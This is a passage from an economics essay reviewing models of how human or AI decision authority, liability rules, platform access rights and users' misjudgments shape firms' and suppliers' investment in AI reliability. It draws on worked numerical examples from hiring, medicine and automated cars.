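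A perfect AI at a finite price is a generous assumption. If the best AI on the market finds the answer 90% of the time, the firm waits until κ falls to about 0.87 and then jumps from a reliability of 0.74 to 0.90. If the best AI finds it only 85% of the time, authority never passes to the AI, however cheap it gets.

The jump also shrinks when the manager has less to contribute. If the manager alone would find an answer only 30% of the time (b = 0.3), authority changes hands earlier, at a κ of about 1.01, and reliability rises from 0.79 to 0.97.

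This makes comparisons between firms hard to interpret. If firms like this one differed only in what reliability costs them, those with a human in charge would all have worse AIs than those with an AI in charge. High costs would explain both the worse AIs and the choice to keep a human in charge, but someone surveying the firms might conclude that human authority had held back the investment. At κ = 1.2, the firm would buy even less reliability if it gave the AI the final say.

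### Other managers

With α = 0.6, β = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the manager's taste in candidates suits the firm badly, but the manager is fairly content with the firm's choice. AI authority is then better at any positive level of reliability, because the manager's favourite is worth too little to the firm, and a manager who likes the AI's candidate almost as much as their own works barely harder when in charge. The first unit of reliability is worth 0.40 under AI authority and 0.23 under human authority, so when reliability is expensive, leaving this manager in charge would lower the budget. At κ = 2, the firm would buy reliability of 0.21 under human authority and 0.29 under AI authority.

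Even with this manager, the order reverses once reliability is cheap enough. At κ = 1.2, the firm would buy 0.77 under human authority and 0.67 under AI authority. Once E passes α, which is 0.6 here, the firm gains when the manager slackens, so it pays extra for reliability. This can happen only when the firm has to keep a human in charge, for example because a law requires it, since a firm free to choose would put the AI in charge.

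The example in the paper by Athey and colleagues sets b = 1, so the manager never fails without help, and an AI with E below α is worth less than nothing under human authority. The firm's payoff becomes

α + βE(E − α)

because the AI makes the manager give up on a share βE of cases. In each of them the firm loses α and gets the AI's answer with probability E, which is a bad trade until E exceeds α.

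With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5 as before, a firm employing such a manager would buy no AI until κ fell below 0.2. It would then buy a perfect one, which improves on the manager by only 0.1. With b = 0.5, the firm already buys reliability of 0.39 at κ = 1.2. The extreme result therefore depends on the manager doing the job perfectly alone, which is true at few firms looking to buy an AI.

### A manager who misjudges the AI

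All of this assumes that the manager knows how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* drops that assumption in its own model, where a worker splits limited capacity between doing each project well and taking on more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always raises total output, even though effort per project falls. If the worker overrates the AI, effort per project can fall so far that a larger AI lowers total output over some range. Underrating the AI slows the gains without reversing them, and it can even help the firm by pushing effort closer to the level the firm wants.

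The result is similar in the hiring example. Suppose the firm has bought an AI with E = 0.55 at κ = 1.0, and the manager in charge believes that it finds the answer 90% of the time. Effort drops from 0.36 to 0.275 and the firm's payoff drops from 0.526 to 0.495, slightly below the payoff under AI authority. Telling the manager the AI's true success rate would therefore gain the firm about 0.03, many times more than the 0.002 at stake in fine-tuning the budget between E = 0.55 and E = 0.64.

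The example also assumes that effort declines smoothly. If effort collapsed at a threshold, as in one version of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, the best budget might be just below that threshold across a wide range of prices, and limiting spending on reliability would matter much more.

### How automation changes who decides

In the example, cheaper reliability moves authority from the manager to the AI. But automation can also take authority from a manager without giving it to a machine. *Strategic automation and decision-making authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2024) models a firm such as a carmaker, with an established division selling gasoline cars and a new one developing electric cars. An executive must decide how far to favor the new division. Its manager knows how much conditions have changed, which the executive doesn't, but cares too much about electric cars. The executive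 can decide with little information or leave the decision to the informed but biased manager.

Automation replaces workers at the bottom of the firm with machines, whose output, unlike the workers', doesn't depend on how well the decision suits their division. An executive who keeps the decision therefore automates the new division, where ignorance does the most damage, while one who delegates it automates the old division to shield it from the manager's bias. What to automate thus depends on who decides, much as the reliability budget does in the hiring example.

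Automation can also change who should hold authority. According to the formulas in the 2021 working version, automating half the tasks in the new division cuts the value of the manager's information to the executive by two-thirds. Whether the executive then takes the decision back depends on the manager's bias. Let w be the weight the manager puts on the other division's profit, with one meaning no bias. Dogan and colleagues show that the executive should decide once the firm can automate a share of at least 3 − 1/w of one division's tasks. For w = 0.4, that share is half. The executive should always decide if w is below one-third, and the manager always should if w is above one-half, so automation changes who decides only in the fairly narrow range between them. If the manager can send the executive reports, that range moves to between 0.6 and about 0.7, because even a slanted report helps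 the executive decide.

When the firm also chooses how much automation to buy, a fall in the price of automation makes central control more likely. The formulas imply a jump in automation here too, because central control is better only above a certain level and a firm that switches must move from below that level to above it. The jump is small because extra automation is worth almost the same under both arrangements near the switch.

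Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, connects this study to recent cuts in middle management at tech companies. The study is theoretical and contains no data on such cuts. In its model, managers lose authority because machines have taken over the work below them, even though nobody has automated the managers' own judgment. The result does not depend on managers' effort, so it would hold even in a firm whose managers never slackened.

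### Authority as a substitute for credibility

Joshua Gans, one of Athey's co-authors, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about good AIs. In *AI as Strategist* (2025), he imagines an AI that sets a firm's strategy, and he asks when it needs formal control over a decision rather than announcing its recommendation and letting the manager choose. He calls the paper a thought experiment and assumes that AIs are better with data and people are better at judgment.

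The core of the argument fits in one line. Let ν be the chance that the AI's view is right, m the chance that the manager's own view is right, and ρ the chance that the manager follows the AI's advice. With control, the decision is right with probability ν. With advice alone, it is right with probability ρν + (1 − ρ)m. Control therefore adds

(1 − ρ)(ν − m)

which is small if the AI knows little more than the manager, and also small if the manager nearly always follows the advice. Gans expects both ν and ρ to rise as data become richer. The value of giving the AI control then tends to rise at first and fall later, with its peak where the AI is already better than the manager but has not yet convinced anyone.

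Gans's two examples show the falling part. For a supply-chain decision with plenty of data, he assumes that the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%, and that the manager follows the AI's advice 85% of the time. Letting the AI decide instead of advise then raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. For entry into a new market, he assumes that the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, and that the manager follows the advice 40% of the time. The gain is then 6 points. The April 2025 version of his paper reports larger gains because its formula for advice includes the manager's accuracy even when the manager adopts the AI's view, which contradicts a rule stated earlier in the paper. Correcting the formula doesn't change which decision gains more. These figures exclude the value of coordinating several decisions, which Gans also counts.

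So a very reliable AI should get the final say in the hiring example, but in Gans's model it may no longer need it. The results differ because the two managers respond differently to a good recommendation. The hiring manager wants a different candidate than the firm does, and so ignores the AI's choice whenever they have found their own favourite, however reliable the AI is. Gans's manager disagrees about what will work and can be persuaded by a good record. That manager also has a fixed chance, m, of being right. If they put in less effort as the AI improved, as the hiring manager does, m would fall and giving the AI control would become somewhat more valuable, but it would still be worth very little if the manager followed nearly all of the AI's advice.

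In the abstract of a later version, Gans emphasizes transparency, arguing that transparent AIs can guide people by influence, while opaque ones need formal control before their expertise is useful. The firm could therefore also spend money on making the AI's reasoning clear, which raises ρ and may achieve as much as transferring authority would.

In a winter 2026 article for *Rotman Management*, Gans advises managers to start some AIs with formal control under human oversight, then let that control lapse once people trust them. This is an odd order for a cautious firm, since the AI has the most power when its record is shortest. It makes sense only if the firm has good evidence of the AI's accuracy that its staff don't yet believe. Gans also describes the more familiar course, in which people supervise an AI closely at first and delegate more as trust builds.

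A firm may not be able to choose authority and reliability separately, because suppliers sell them together. Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Delegation and Oversight*, models a supplier whose products differ in how much the AI may do unaided and how rich an interface the user gets for directing it. In the model, a richer interface also reduces the AI's errors, and customers who gain more from delegating buy more autonomy and a richer interface. He illustrates the pattern with 14 general-purpose commercial products, whose scores for autonomy and interface richness have a correlation of 0.90, though he selected the products himself and scored them with ChatGPT's help.

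In this model, at least under its regularity conditions, more precise AIs lead to more delegation and can bring in customers who would not have delegated before. The effect is weakened because the AI decides whether to accept a task without accounting for what the user gives up by delegating. As precision rises, AIs that are worse at the task also start accepting it, and the user can't tell them apart from the good ones. The bundling has a more direct cost for a firm that wants fewer errors but means to keep a person in charge, because the product with the better interface may come with autonomy that the firm pays for and never uses.

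## The case that suppliers underinvest when the user answers for errors

In the hiring example, the firm chose how reliable its AI should be and bore the consequences. Most firms buy their AI from a supplier, which gains from a better hire only through the price it can charge. Whether the supplier spends enough on reliability depends on what buyers will pay for, which depends partly on who is liable when the AI's errors harm someone.

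Obidzinski and Oytana, two economists at French universities, have modelled this problem twice. In both models the buyer also works with the AI, so the user is both principal and human agent. The conflict is therefore between the AI's maker, the user and the third parties who suffer from errors, rather than between a firm and its employee. Underinvestment here means that the maker spends less on reliability than is socially optimal.

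### What the price can achieve

Suppose the law makes the user pay for all the harm, and the user knows exactly how reliable the AI is. Let C₀ be the user's total cost without the AI, counting both effort and compensation for harm, and let C(E) be the same cost with an AI of reliability E. The user will pay at most C₀ − C(E). A maker without competitors can charge that much, so if the AI costs K(E) to develop, the maker's profit is

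C₀ − C(E) − K(E)

C₀ doesn't depend on the AI, so the supplier maximises its profit by minimising C(E) + K(E), which is the total cost to society. If an upgrade saves a firm $50,000 in compensation to wrongly rejected applicants, the supplier can add $50,000 to the price, so it will develop the upgrade if doing so costs less than $50,000.

The user's effort is efficient too. It falls as the AI improves, but a user who bears all the harm drops a check only when the check costs more than the harm it prevents. Requiring the maker to pay part of the harm would not improve the AI, because the maker already bears the full harm through the price, and it would make the user less careful. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore find in their 2025 model that full user liability is best when users judge the AI correctly. In 2005, Hay and Spier reached a similar result for ordinary products, provided that consumers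 can afford the damages. If they can't, the maker should cover the shortfall.

So holding the user liable doesn't by itself cause underinvestment. It does so when users misjudge what they are buying.

### Users who overlook their own inattention

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, consider an AI that handles some cases alone and passes the rest to the user, like a self-driving car that sometimes requires its driver to take over. This is a form of AI authority, and the AI's autonomy (the share of cases it handles alone) corresponds to E. In their model, harm occurs only when the user steps in. The more autonomous the AI, the less attentive the user is at that moment, and the greater the harm.

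Sophisticated users know this about themselves, but naive users believe they will always react correctly and so expect no harm. In the paper's numerical example, the trouble of stepping in counts as a loss of 40 for the user, and the other figures are as follows.

| Autonomy | Chance that the user must step in | Expected harm when the user steps in | Development cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
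| None | 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 0.2 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

High autonomy is best for society. A quarter of users are naive and value the AI only for the trouble it spares them, at 0.4 × 40 = 16 for low autonomy and 0.8 × 40 = 32 for high. If the maker charges these prices and users bear all the harm, the maker earns 16 − 5 = 11 from low autonomy and 32 − 25 = 7 from high, so it chooses low. High autonomy would cut expected harm from 12 to 6, but the price depends on what naive users will pay, and they will pay nothing for that reduction.

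The price of 16 is slightly too high. A sophisticated user who bears all the harm faces a cost of 50 without the AI and 0.6 × 60 = 36 with low autonomy, so this user saves only 14. The example differs from the general model, which assumes that autonomy lowers expected harm, because adopting the low-autonomy AI here raises it from 10 to 12. To sell to everyone, the maker must charge 14. It then earns 9, which is still more than 7, so the conclusion holds.

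If the maker is strictly liable, it pays for all the harm whether or not it was at fault. At the original prices, low autonomy then yields 16 − 12 − 5 = −1 and high autonomy yields 32 − 6 − 25 = 1, so the maker switches to high. But it can earn more by raising the price to 42 and selling only to sophisticated users, which yields 0.75 × (42 − 6) − 25 = 2. They would pay that much for high autonomy because buying the AI also frees them from the harm of 10 that they would have to pay for without it. The naive quarter of users then goes without the AI. If development costs were slightly higher, a strictly liable maker might not develop the AI at all.

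Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that lawmakers may have to trade a better AI against wider adoption. Their example leaves out the option of selling the low-autonomy AI only to sophisticated users, which makes the trade-off worse. Under strict liability, that AI is worth 26 to a sophisticated user, so this option earns the maker 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5, more than either 1 or 2. The social cost is then 44.5, compared with 41 when users bear all the harm. With these numbers, the maker chooses low autonomy however the law divides liability, and it sells to everyone only if users bear more than about 54% of the harm.

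Strict liability works better when most users are naive. If the proportions were reversed, so that 75% of users were naive and 25% sophisticated, the maker could no longer make money from the sophisticated users alone. It would sell high autonomy to everyone, and social cost would be at its lowest, 39.

The general model shows where the shortfall comes from. Let s be the user's liability share and 1 − s the maker's. Let k be the trouble of stepping in, and R the reduction in expected harm from a small increase in autonomy. The gains from that increase are

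Society: k + R

Maker selling to everyone: k + (1 − s)R

The maker ignores the part of R that falls on users, because naive users won't pay to avoid harm they don't expect. If it sells only to sophisticated users, the liability share doesn't affect how much autonomy it chooses, because it pays for the harm either through liability or through a lower price. The level of autonomy it chooses is then right for that smaller market, but too low for a market that includes everyone.

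An extension assumes that all users know their attention drifts and can make an effort to be more attentive. Full user liability is then best again, because any liability on the maker makes users less attentive. The case for holding the maker liable therefore depends on enough users not knowing that their attention drifts.

### Users who overrate the AI

The 2025 paper deals with a different mistake and an AI that only advises. Suppose the AI predicts whether a patient has a disease and is right with probability E. After a positive prediction, a physician can investigate whether intensive treatment would benefit this patient if the disease is present, and finds out with probability e. The physician treats the patient unless the investigation shows that treatment would not help. After a negative prediction, the patient goes untreated. The physician therefore has only limited authority, to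 veto treatment but not to start it.

Treating someone who doesn't have the disease causes harm c. The physician's investigation prevents some of this harm, because it sometimes stops a treatment that a false prediction would have triggered. If treatment would benefit a sick patient with probability v, and the physician believes the AI to be right with probability Ẽ, the physician works up to the point where

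s(1 − Ẽ)(1 − v)c = g′(e)

A physician puts efficient effort into investigating if they pay for all of the harm (s = 1) and estimate the AI's errors correctly (Ẽ = E). A physician who overrates the AI, or who pays for only part of the harm, investigates too little.

Users pay for the accuracy they perceive, so when they bear full liability, the maker's marginal revenue from an improvement is its social value multiplied by Ẽ′, the rate at which perceived accuracy rises with true accuracy. Suppose users perceive 80% accuracy as 95% and 90% accuracy as 97%. A maker that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% delivers ten points but is paid for two, so it will invest too little. But if users perceive 80% as 82% and 85% as 95%, a maker that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% delivers five points and is paid for thirteen, so it may invest too much.

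Obidzinski and Oytana treat both cases as possible, but one reason to expect underinvestment more often is that perceived accuracy can't exceed 100%. If users believe that an AI which is right 80% of the time is right 95% of the time, the maker can improve it by 20 points, but perceived accuracy can rise by only 5. From any level that users overrate, perceived accuracy must rise by less than actual accuracy on the way to 100%, so overinvestment is possible only over part of the range. The 2022 version of their paper reported only underinvestment.

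### When the maker should pay more

If users underestimate the value of improvements, the natural remedy is to make the maker pay for some of the harm. This gives it a reason to improve the AI that doesn't depend on what users believe. But users put in less effort as the AI improves, and a liable maker loses money when they do. It may therefore limit the AI's accuracy to keep users working, the same motive Athey and colleagues described for a firm and its employees. Obidzinski and Oytana find that, on balance, making the maker liable can either raise or lower accuracy.

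If users overestimate the value of improvements, accuracy starts out too high, and making the maker pay for a larger share of the harm lowers it. Users then have less reason to work because they pay for less of the harm, but more reason because the AI is less accurate. If the second effect is stronger, they work harder.

A calculation with illustrative inputs, which do not come from the paper, shows how much the size of the misjudgment matters. Suppose the harm from a wrong treatment and the benefit from a right one are both 1, and a sick patient has an even chance of benefiting from treatment. Accuracy E costs (E − 0.5)², effort e costs 0.075e², and the user makes an effort only after a positive prediction.

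| Who pays for harm, and what users believe | AI accuracy | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 79% | 0.223 |
| User pays, expecting half of the AI's true error rate | 65% | 0.246 |
| User pays, expecting 90% of the AI's true error rate | 75% | 0.224 |
| Maker pays | 88% | 0.234 |

When the maker pays for all the harm from errors, users have nothing at stake, so they make no effort and leave everything to the AI. The maker then builds an AI that is more accurate than is socially optimal. This is still better than user liability if users expect only half of the errors, because user liability would then produce a much worse AI. If they expect 90% of the errors, user liability comes very close to the optimum, and shifting the harm to the maker raises social cost. Some overrating of the AI is therefore not enough to justify holding the maker liable.

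The effect of a misjudgment on users' effort depends on its size relative to the error rate. If users believe an AI is right 99% of the time and it is actually right 98% of the time, it makes twice as many errors as they expect. If they believe it is right 82% of the time and the true figure is 80%, it makes only about a tenth more errors than they expect. Obidzinski and Oytana's condition for shifting some liability to the maker gives the effect on effort more weight in the first case, so a one-point misjudgment can matter more than a two-point one.

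Some users underrate AI instead. The model predicts that these users work too hard when they are fully liable, and that the maker's investment again depends on how perceived accuracy changes as true accuracy rises.

### Automated cars and the problem of judging care

Instead of splitting the harm, the law can apply a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took less care than required. Economists who study automated cars disagree about whether such a rule encourages makers to invest.

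*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a single maker of fully autonomous cars that competes with ordinary human-driven ones. The maker can pay for research that makes it cheaper to prevent accidents. If drivers and the maker are both strictly liable, the maker gains from every accident the research prevents, and its incentive to invest is usually efficient. The exception is research that would make it worth selling to drivers who can already avoid accidents cheaply. To attract them, the maker has to cut the price for everyone, so it gains less than society does.

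Negligence rules always lead to underinvestment in this model. A maker that meets the required standard doesn't pay for accidents, so it gains nothing from preventing more of them. If its technology improves, the law requires more care from it. Careful drivers also escape liability, so they will pay for an autonomous car only to save themselves the effort of driving carefully. De Chiara and colleagues recommend strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it has matured. The switch matters most if potential victims can do a lot to avoid accidents, because a negligence rule gives them a reason to take care.

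The car in this model has no driver whose attention might slip. In *Liability for Robots* (2021), Guerra, Parisi and Pi instead include a human operator who can override the machine. They propose that a negligent operator or victim should pay for the accident, and that the maker should pay when both were careful. This gives the operator and the victim a reason to take care, and because they do, the maker expects to pay for the accidents that remain.

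In their model, the expected loss from accidents is A/r, where r is the maker's spending on research and A depends on how much people use the machine and how careful they are. The maker minimises r + A/r, so it spends r = √A, which is also the best choice for society. This works even if buyers can't tell which machines are safe, because a maker that cuts back on safety pays more in compensation than it saves. In a competitive market, the cheapest machines are therefore also efficiently safe.

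Guerra and colleagues obtain this result by assuming that courts can tell whether the operator was careful. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that courts can't, because the user's effort is mental, so they rule out a negligence standard for users. The difference matters most for inattention. If a court finds a driver negligent for inattention, the maker pays nothing, even if the driver's mind predictably wandered because the car so rarely needed a driver.

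Holding the maker to a negligence standard instead has other problems. A court would have to know what level of accuracy is worth its cost, and makers usually know more about this than courts do. A minimum standard also can't correct a maker that invests too much. The 2022 version of the paper was more favorable to negligence, finding that it generally achieves the best outcome where a court can apply it.

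### Bargaining over whether an AI agent may act

A supplier can also underinvest because someone else can block the use of its product. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider who has the right to decide whether an AI agent may act inside a user's account on a digital platform, the user or the platform. An agent might, for instance, shop on a retailer's site, which the user is already allowed to do by hand.

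In the model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform all invest before they bargain over the proceeds, and no contract can specify these investments. If the platform can refuse access, it can demand a large share once the provider has invested. The provider foresees this and invests less, which economists call a hold-up problem.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could come together. Let G be the net value when all three cooperate, and let UA, AP and UP be what the user and provider, the provider and platform, and the user and platform could achieve in pairs. The provider receives

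(2G + UA + AP − 2UP)/6

If the platform can refuse access, UA is zero. If the user has the right to let the agent in, UA is positive and grows with the provider's investment, so the provider invests more. The provider still invests too little, because the harm that an agent may cause to the platform and to outsiders enters the formula only through G, and so the provider receives just a third of the value of reducing that harm.

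Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. The platform must admit any agent that meets a published limit on risk, and may refuse any other. In their illustrative simulation, the provider invests 1.01 if the platform decides, and welfare falls 19.5% short of the optimum. If the user decides, investment is 1.08 and the shortfall is 17.5%. Under the best certification rule, investment is 1.96 and the shortfall is 9.5%. They give the socially optimal investment as 1.89, but their formulas imply about 2.1. Their figures for output and risk don't follow from the formulas either, though the welfare figures do.

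In this example, giving the user the right to decide raises investment by only about 7%, and most of the improvement comes from the certification requirement. Certification requires more than the provider would choose to invest to gain access, so someone may have to subsidise the investment or offer relief from fees or liability.

The model also uses a single number for everything the provider invests in, so it doesn't separate reliability from the agent's capability or compliance with rules. In a stylised shopping case, nearly all the gain from certification comes from higher output, and just over 1% comes from lower risk. The result is therefore better evidence that access rights affect investment in agents generally than that they affect spending on avoiding errors. Who should decide also depends on the assumptions. Platform control does better where the platform's own investment in security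 and infrastructure creates most of the value, or where agents pose large risks to others.

### Whether contracts, reputation and competition are enough

Defenders of markets can reply that suppliers have reasons to make reliable products whatever the law requires. Buyers can demand warranties, suppliers with a record of failures lose customers, and competitors can offer more reliable products. Polinsky and Shavell, whose work De Chiara and colleagues cite, argued in 2009 that product liability is most useful where market forces and regulation are weak.

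The reply is convincing for a large firm that tests an AI on its own records before buying. Such a firm knows roughly how often the AI is wrong, which is the main condition for the efficient benchmark. It can also negotiate a contract that makes the supplier pay for errors above an agreed rate.

Contracts help less when the buyer underestimates how often the AI errs. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 100 decisions and the buyer expects 10. A warranty that pays $1,000 per error costs the supplier $20,000, but the buyer thinks it is worth $10,000. The buyer won't pay enough to cover the supplier's cost, so the supplier has no reason to offer it. The naive users in the 2024 model expect no harm and would pay nothing for a warranty. Voluntary contracts are therefore least likely to help the buyers who most need them. Choi and Spier found in 2014 that when buyers can't observe a maker's precautions,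 barring the two sides from waiving the maker's liability can help.

Competition has a similar limit. Obidzinski and Oytana expect competing makers to offer different products to naive and sophisticated users, with the efficient level of autonomy for the sophisticated and too little for the naive. Their numerical example shows why, assuming each product's price just covers its development cost per user. When users are liable for all harm, a sophisticated user gains 36 − 25 = 11 net of price from high autonomy and 14 − 5 = 9 from low, and so buys the high-autonomy product. A naive user expects to gain 32 − 25 = 7 from high autonomy and 16 − 5 = 11 from low, and so buys the low-autonomy product. Competing makers supply what each type of user wants, but the third parties harmed by naive users have no say in the purchase.

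Competitors may still help by telling users that they overrate a supplier's AI, which a monopolist has no reason to do. But competition doesn't simply replace liability. De Chiara and colleagues cite 2017 work by Chen and Hua in which the best level of product liability rises as rival products become more alike, but first falls and then rises as the number of competitors grows.

Reputation brings buyers' beliefs closer to the truth only when errors come to light. A firm that hires the wrong person on an AI's advice will probably notice within months, but it usually never finds out if it rejected the right one. A supplier whose AI's errors are mostly wrongful rejections can therefore keep a good reputation without spending anything to reduce them.

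## The case that human authority calls for an AI as reliable as possible

If a manager is free to ignore an AI, making it more reliable seems unlikely to harm the manager. The argument for making an AI as reliable as possible when a human has authority starts from this idea and from a theorem about information that is much older than the models of hidden effort.

### The right to ignore information

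In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for anyone who might use it. Suppose an AI correctly sorts 90% of suitable applicants and 90% of unsuitable ones. A manager could reverse one in eight of its verdicts at random and so turn it into an AI that is right 80% of the time. The manager can therefore do everything with the better AI that the worse one allows, and never has to do worse on average. Economists call adding noise in this way garbling. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that one source is a garbling of another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and stakes, can do at least as well with the other. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the result to experiments with any number of outcomes.

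A less accurate AI can provide better information in this sense. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, an AI that rejects everyone is right 90% of the time but doesn't help the manager decide whom to interview. An AI that correctly classifies 80% of the suitable applicants and 80% of the unsuitable ones selects 260 people, 80 of them suitable, which is a much better pool to interview from than the original 1,000.

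Blackwell's theorem covers one person who makes the decision, bears all its consequences and draws the right conclusions from the evidence. Such a person may well work less when the AI improves, but is never worse off, because they keep the time they save. In a firm, the manager keeps the time saved while the firm bears the consequences of any errors, so the result of Athey and colleagues doesn't contradict the theorem.

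The result can also fail when interests conflict. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) considers an experimenter whose data someone else will act on, such as a drug company whose trial a regulator will judge. It assumes that the other person's action depends only on the beliefs the data justify. Better data are then guaranteed not to hurt the experimenter if and only if the experimenter's expected loss is a concave function of those beliefs, meaning that moving beliefs closer to certainty never raises the average loss. A firm that buys an AI for its manager is in the experimenter's position. If the AI also helps the manager find candidates who suit the manager but not the firm, a better AI can cost the firm money even if the manager works as hard as before.

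Conflict doesn't always have this effect. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) shows that more information can't hurt a player in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. But according to *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), a decision-maker who relies on an informed adviser can lose by learning something beforehand.

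### Managers who misread the AI

Mistaken beliefs can do damage even when everyone wants the same thing. An example from *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) can be recast as a hiring decision. A good hire gains the firm 20, a bad one costs it 30, and half the candidates are good, so the manager should hire only when more than 60% sure. An AI that correctly rules out one candidate in nine leaves the others with a 56% chance of being good. A manager who overreacts and puts that chance at 62.5% will hire, losing the firm about 1.9 per hire on average. Without the AI, the manager would have hired nobody and lost nothing.

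One cause of overreaction is double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI as an independent second opinion when it has used the same evidence as they have. If a CV justifies a 56% chance, and the AI reports 56% from the same CV, a manager who counts the evidence twice arrives at 62% and hires.

In their model, the damage depends on how much of the AI's information the human already has. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. If it is large, the human never gains from the AI, and the firm should let either the human or the AI decide alone. The moderate case supports a version of the view that human authority calls for reliability, because a firm in that position should use either a sufficiently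 capable AI or no AI at all.

A sceptical manager creates a different problem, because Whitmeyer notes that a person who underreacts to information is never worse off with some than with none, but can be worse off with more than with less. Suppose the manager moves only halfway from 50% to whatever figure the AI's evidence justifies. One AI identifies a third of candidates as certainly bad and gives the rest a 75% chance of being good. The manager reads 75% as 62.5% and hires that group, earning the firm 5 per candidate on average. A more informative AI splits the same group into equal halves, with chances of 62.5% and 87.5%. The manager reads 62.5% as 56% and turns that half away, so the average falls to 4.6. Training the manager to read the scores correctly would bring the average back to 5.

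### Prediction and judgment

In the models so far, the human and the AI mostly do the same work, so one can replace the other. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives them different jobs. The AI predicts what is true, and the human judges what each outcome would be worth. For example, a bank's AI can estimate whether a card payment is fraudulent, but a person has to weigh the harm of refusing an honest customer against the cost of approving a fraud.

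An example with illustrative numbers shows how their model works. A manager can hire a candidate or leave the post empty, which is worth 6. The candidate is equally likely to be a specialist or a generalist. The manager hasn't yet worked out what the team needs, so for each type, the hire is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Thinking through one type takes time, and the delay removes a share of the decision's value. An AI that predicts the candidate's type lets the manager think through only that type.

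| Share of value left after thinking about one type | Payoff without the AI | Payoff with the AI | Worth of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 6.00 | 6.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.94 | 6.35 | 7.52 | 1.17 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

If thinking is very slow, the manager leaves the post empty with or without the AI. At 0.85, thinking is worthwhile only with the AI. Over this middle range, prediction and judgment are complements, so improving either makes the other more valuable. Above about 0.94, they become substitutes. A quick-thinking manager without the AI would consider both types if the first looked promising, so the AI mainly saves thinking that would have been quick anyway.

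Where AI reliability and human effort are complements, a better AI gives people more reason to think, so it increases their effort instead of crowding it out. This is probably the best reason to expect human authority to increase spending on reliability. But the person in the model receives the full benefit of their own judgment. A manager on a fixed wage may not think harder when doing so becomes more valuable to the firm.

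Whether a better AI makes human judgment more valuable also depends on the kind of judgment. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a firm that takes the safe option unless something favors the risky one. Without a good prediction, the firm changes its decision only if it discovers a hidden advantage in the risky option. With a good prediction, it often takes the risk, and discovering a hidden problem would then change its decision. A better AI therefore makes a recruiter's skill at spotting overlooked talent less valuable and their skill at spotting concealed problems more valuable. If a recruiter is equally good at both, better prediction makes their judgment more valuable overall only when a bad hire loses more than twice what a good one gains, both compared with leaving the post empty.

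Good judgment can even be a reason to choose a less reliable AI. Suppose the developer can make an AI recommend candidates more often, but with more mistaken recommendations. The 2018 paper finds that when hidden problems are costly enough, a firm whose staff are better at spotting them should accept lower reliability in exchange for more recommendations. The 2019 chapter states the opposite in its conclusion, that better judgment makes accuracy more valuable relative to frequency. So even if people and prediction are complements, a firm shouldn't necessarily spend its money on reducing errors.

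### A threshold for following the AI

When a human has the final say, the gains from a more reliable AI can also be concentrated in a narrow range of accuracy. Suppose a manager sorts 80% of applications correctly and follows the AI only if it is at least 5 points better. Improving the AI from 70% to 80% leaves the joint result at 80%. Improving it from 84% to 86% raises the joint result to 86%, because the manager starts following the AI.

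If the firm receives 1,000 applications and each correct decision is worth $100, raising the AI's reliability from 84% to 86% is worth $6,000 with the manager in charge and $2,000 with the AI in charge. Raising it from 70% to 80% is worth nothing with the manager in charge and $10,000 with the AI in charge. A firm that keeps the manager in charge and upgrades in small steps could easily stop too soon, because going from 80% to 82% and then to 84% brings no return.

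The flat part of this pattern can occur even when the manager isn't stubborn. Suppose the manager and the AI each give only a yes or a no, suitable and unsuitable applicants are equally common, and neither judge errs more on one group than the other. A rational manager should then follow whichever judge is more accurate, so an AI below 80% accuracy is useless to a manager at 80%. Economists have known of similar cases since 1984, when Radner and Stiglitz showed that a small amount of information can have no marginal value. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) explains that if such information is useful, it must bring increasing returns over some range. The pattern depends partly on how the amount of information is measured, though. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural measure removes the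 increasing returns entirely.

The jump at 85%, however, comes from the manager's mistake. A rational manager would follow the AI as soon as it passed 80%, and the firm would then gain one point for each further point of reliability. Improving the AI from 84% to 86% looks so valuable because it recovers the four points the manager was losing by not following it. Persuading the manager to trust the 84% AI would recover the same four points, perhaps more cheaply.

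The threshold is also less sharp if the manager is better at judging some applications than others. Suppose the manager is right about 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half. An AI that is right 75% of the time on both is less accurate than the manager overall, but if the manager follows it only on the hard half, their joint accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. With many kinds of application, each has its own threshold, so the total gain rises more smoothly as the AI becomes more reliable. The example also holds the manager's effort fixed, which may not be realistic once the manager always follows the AI.

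### Corrections as training data

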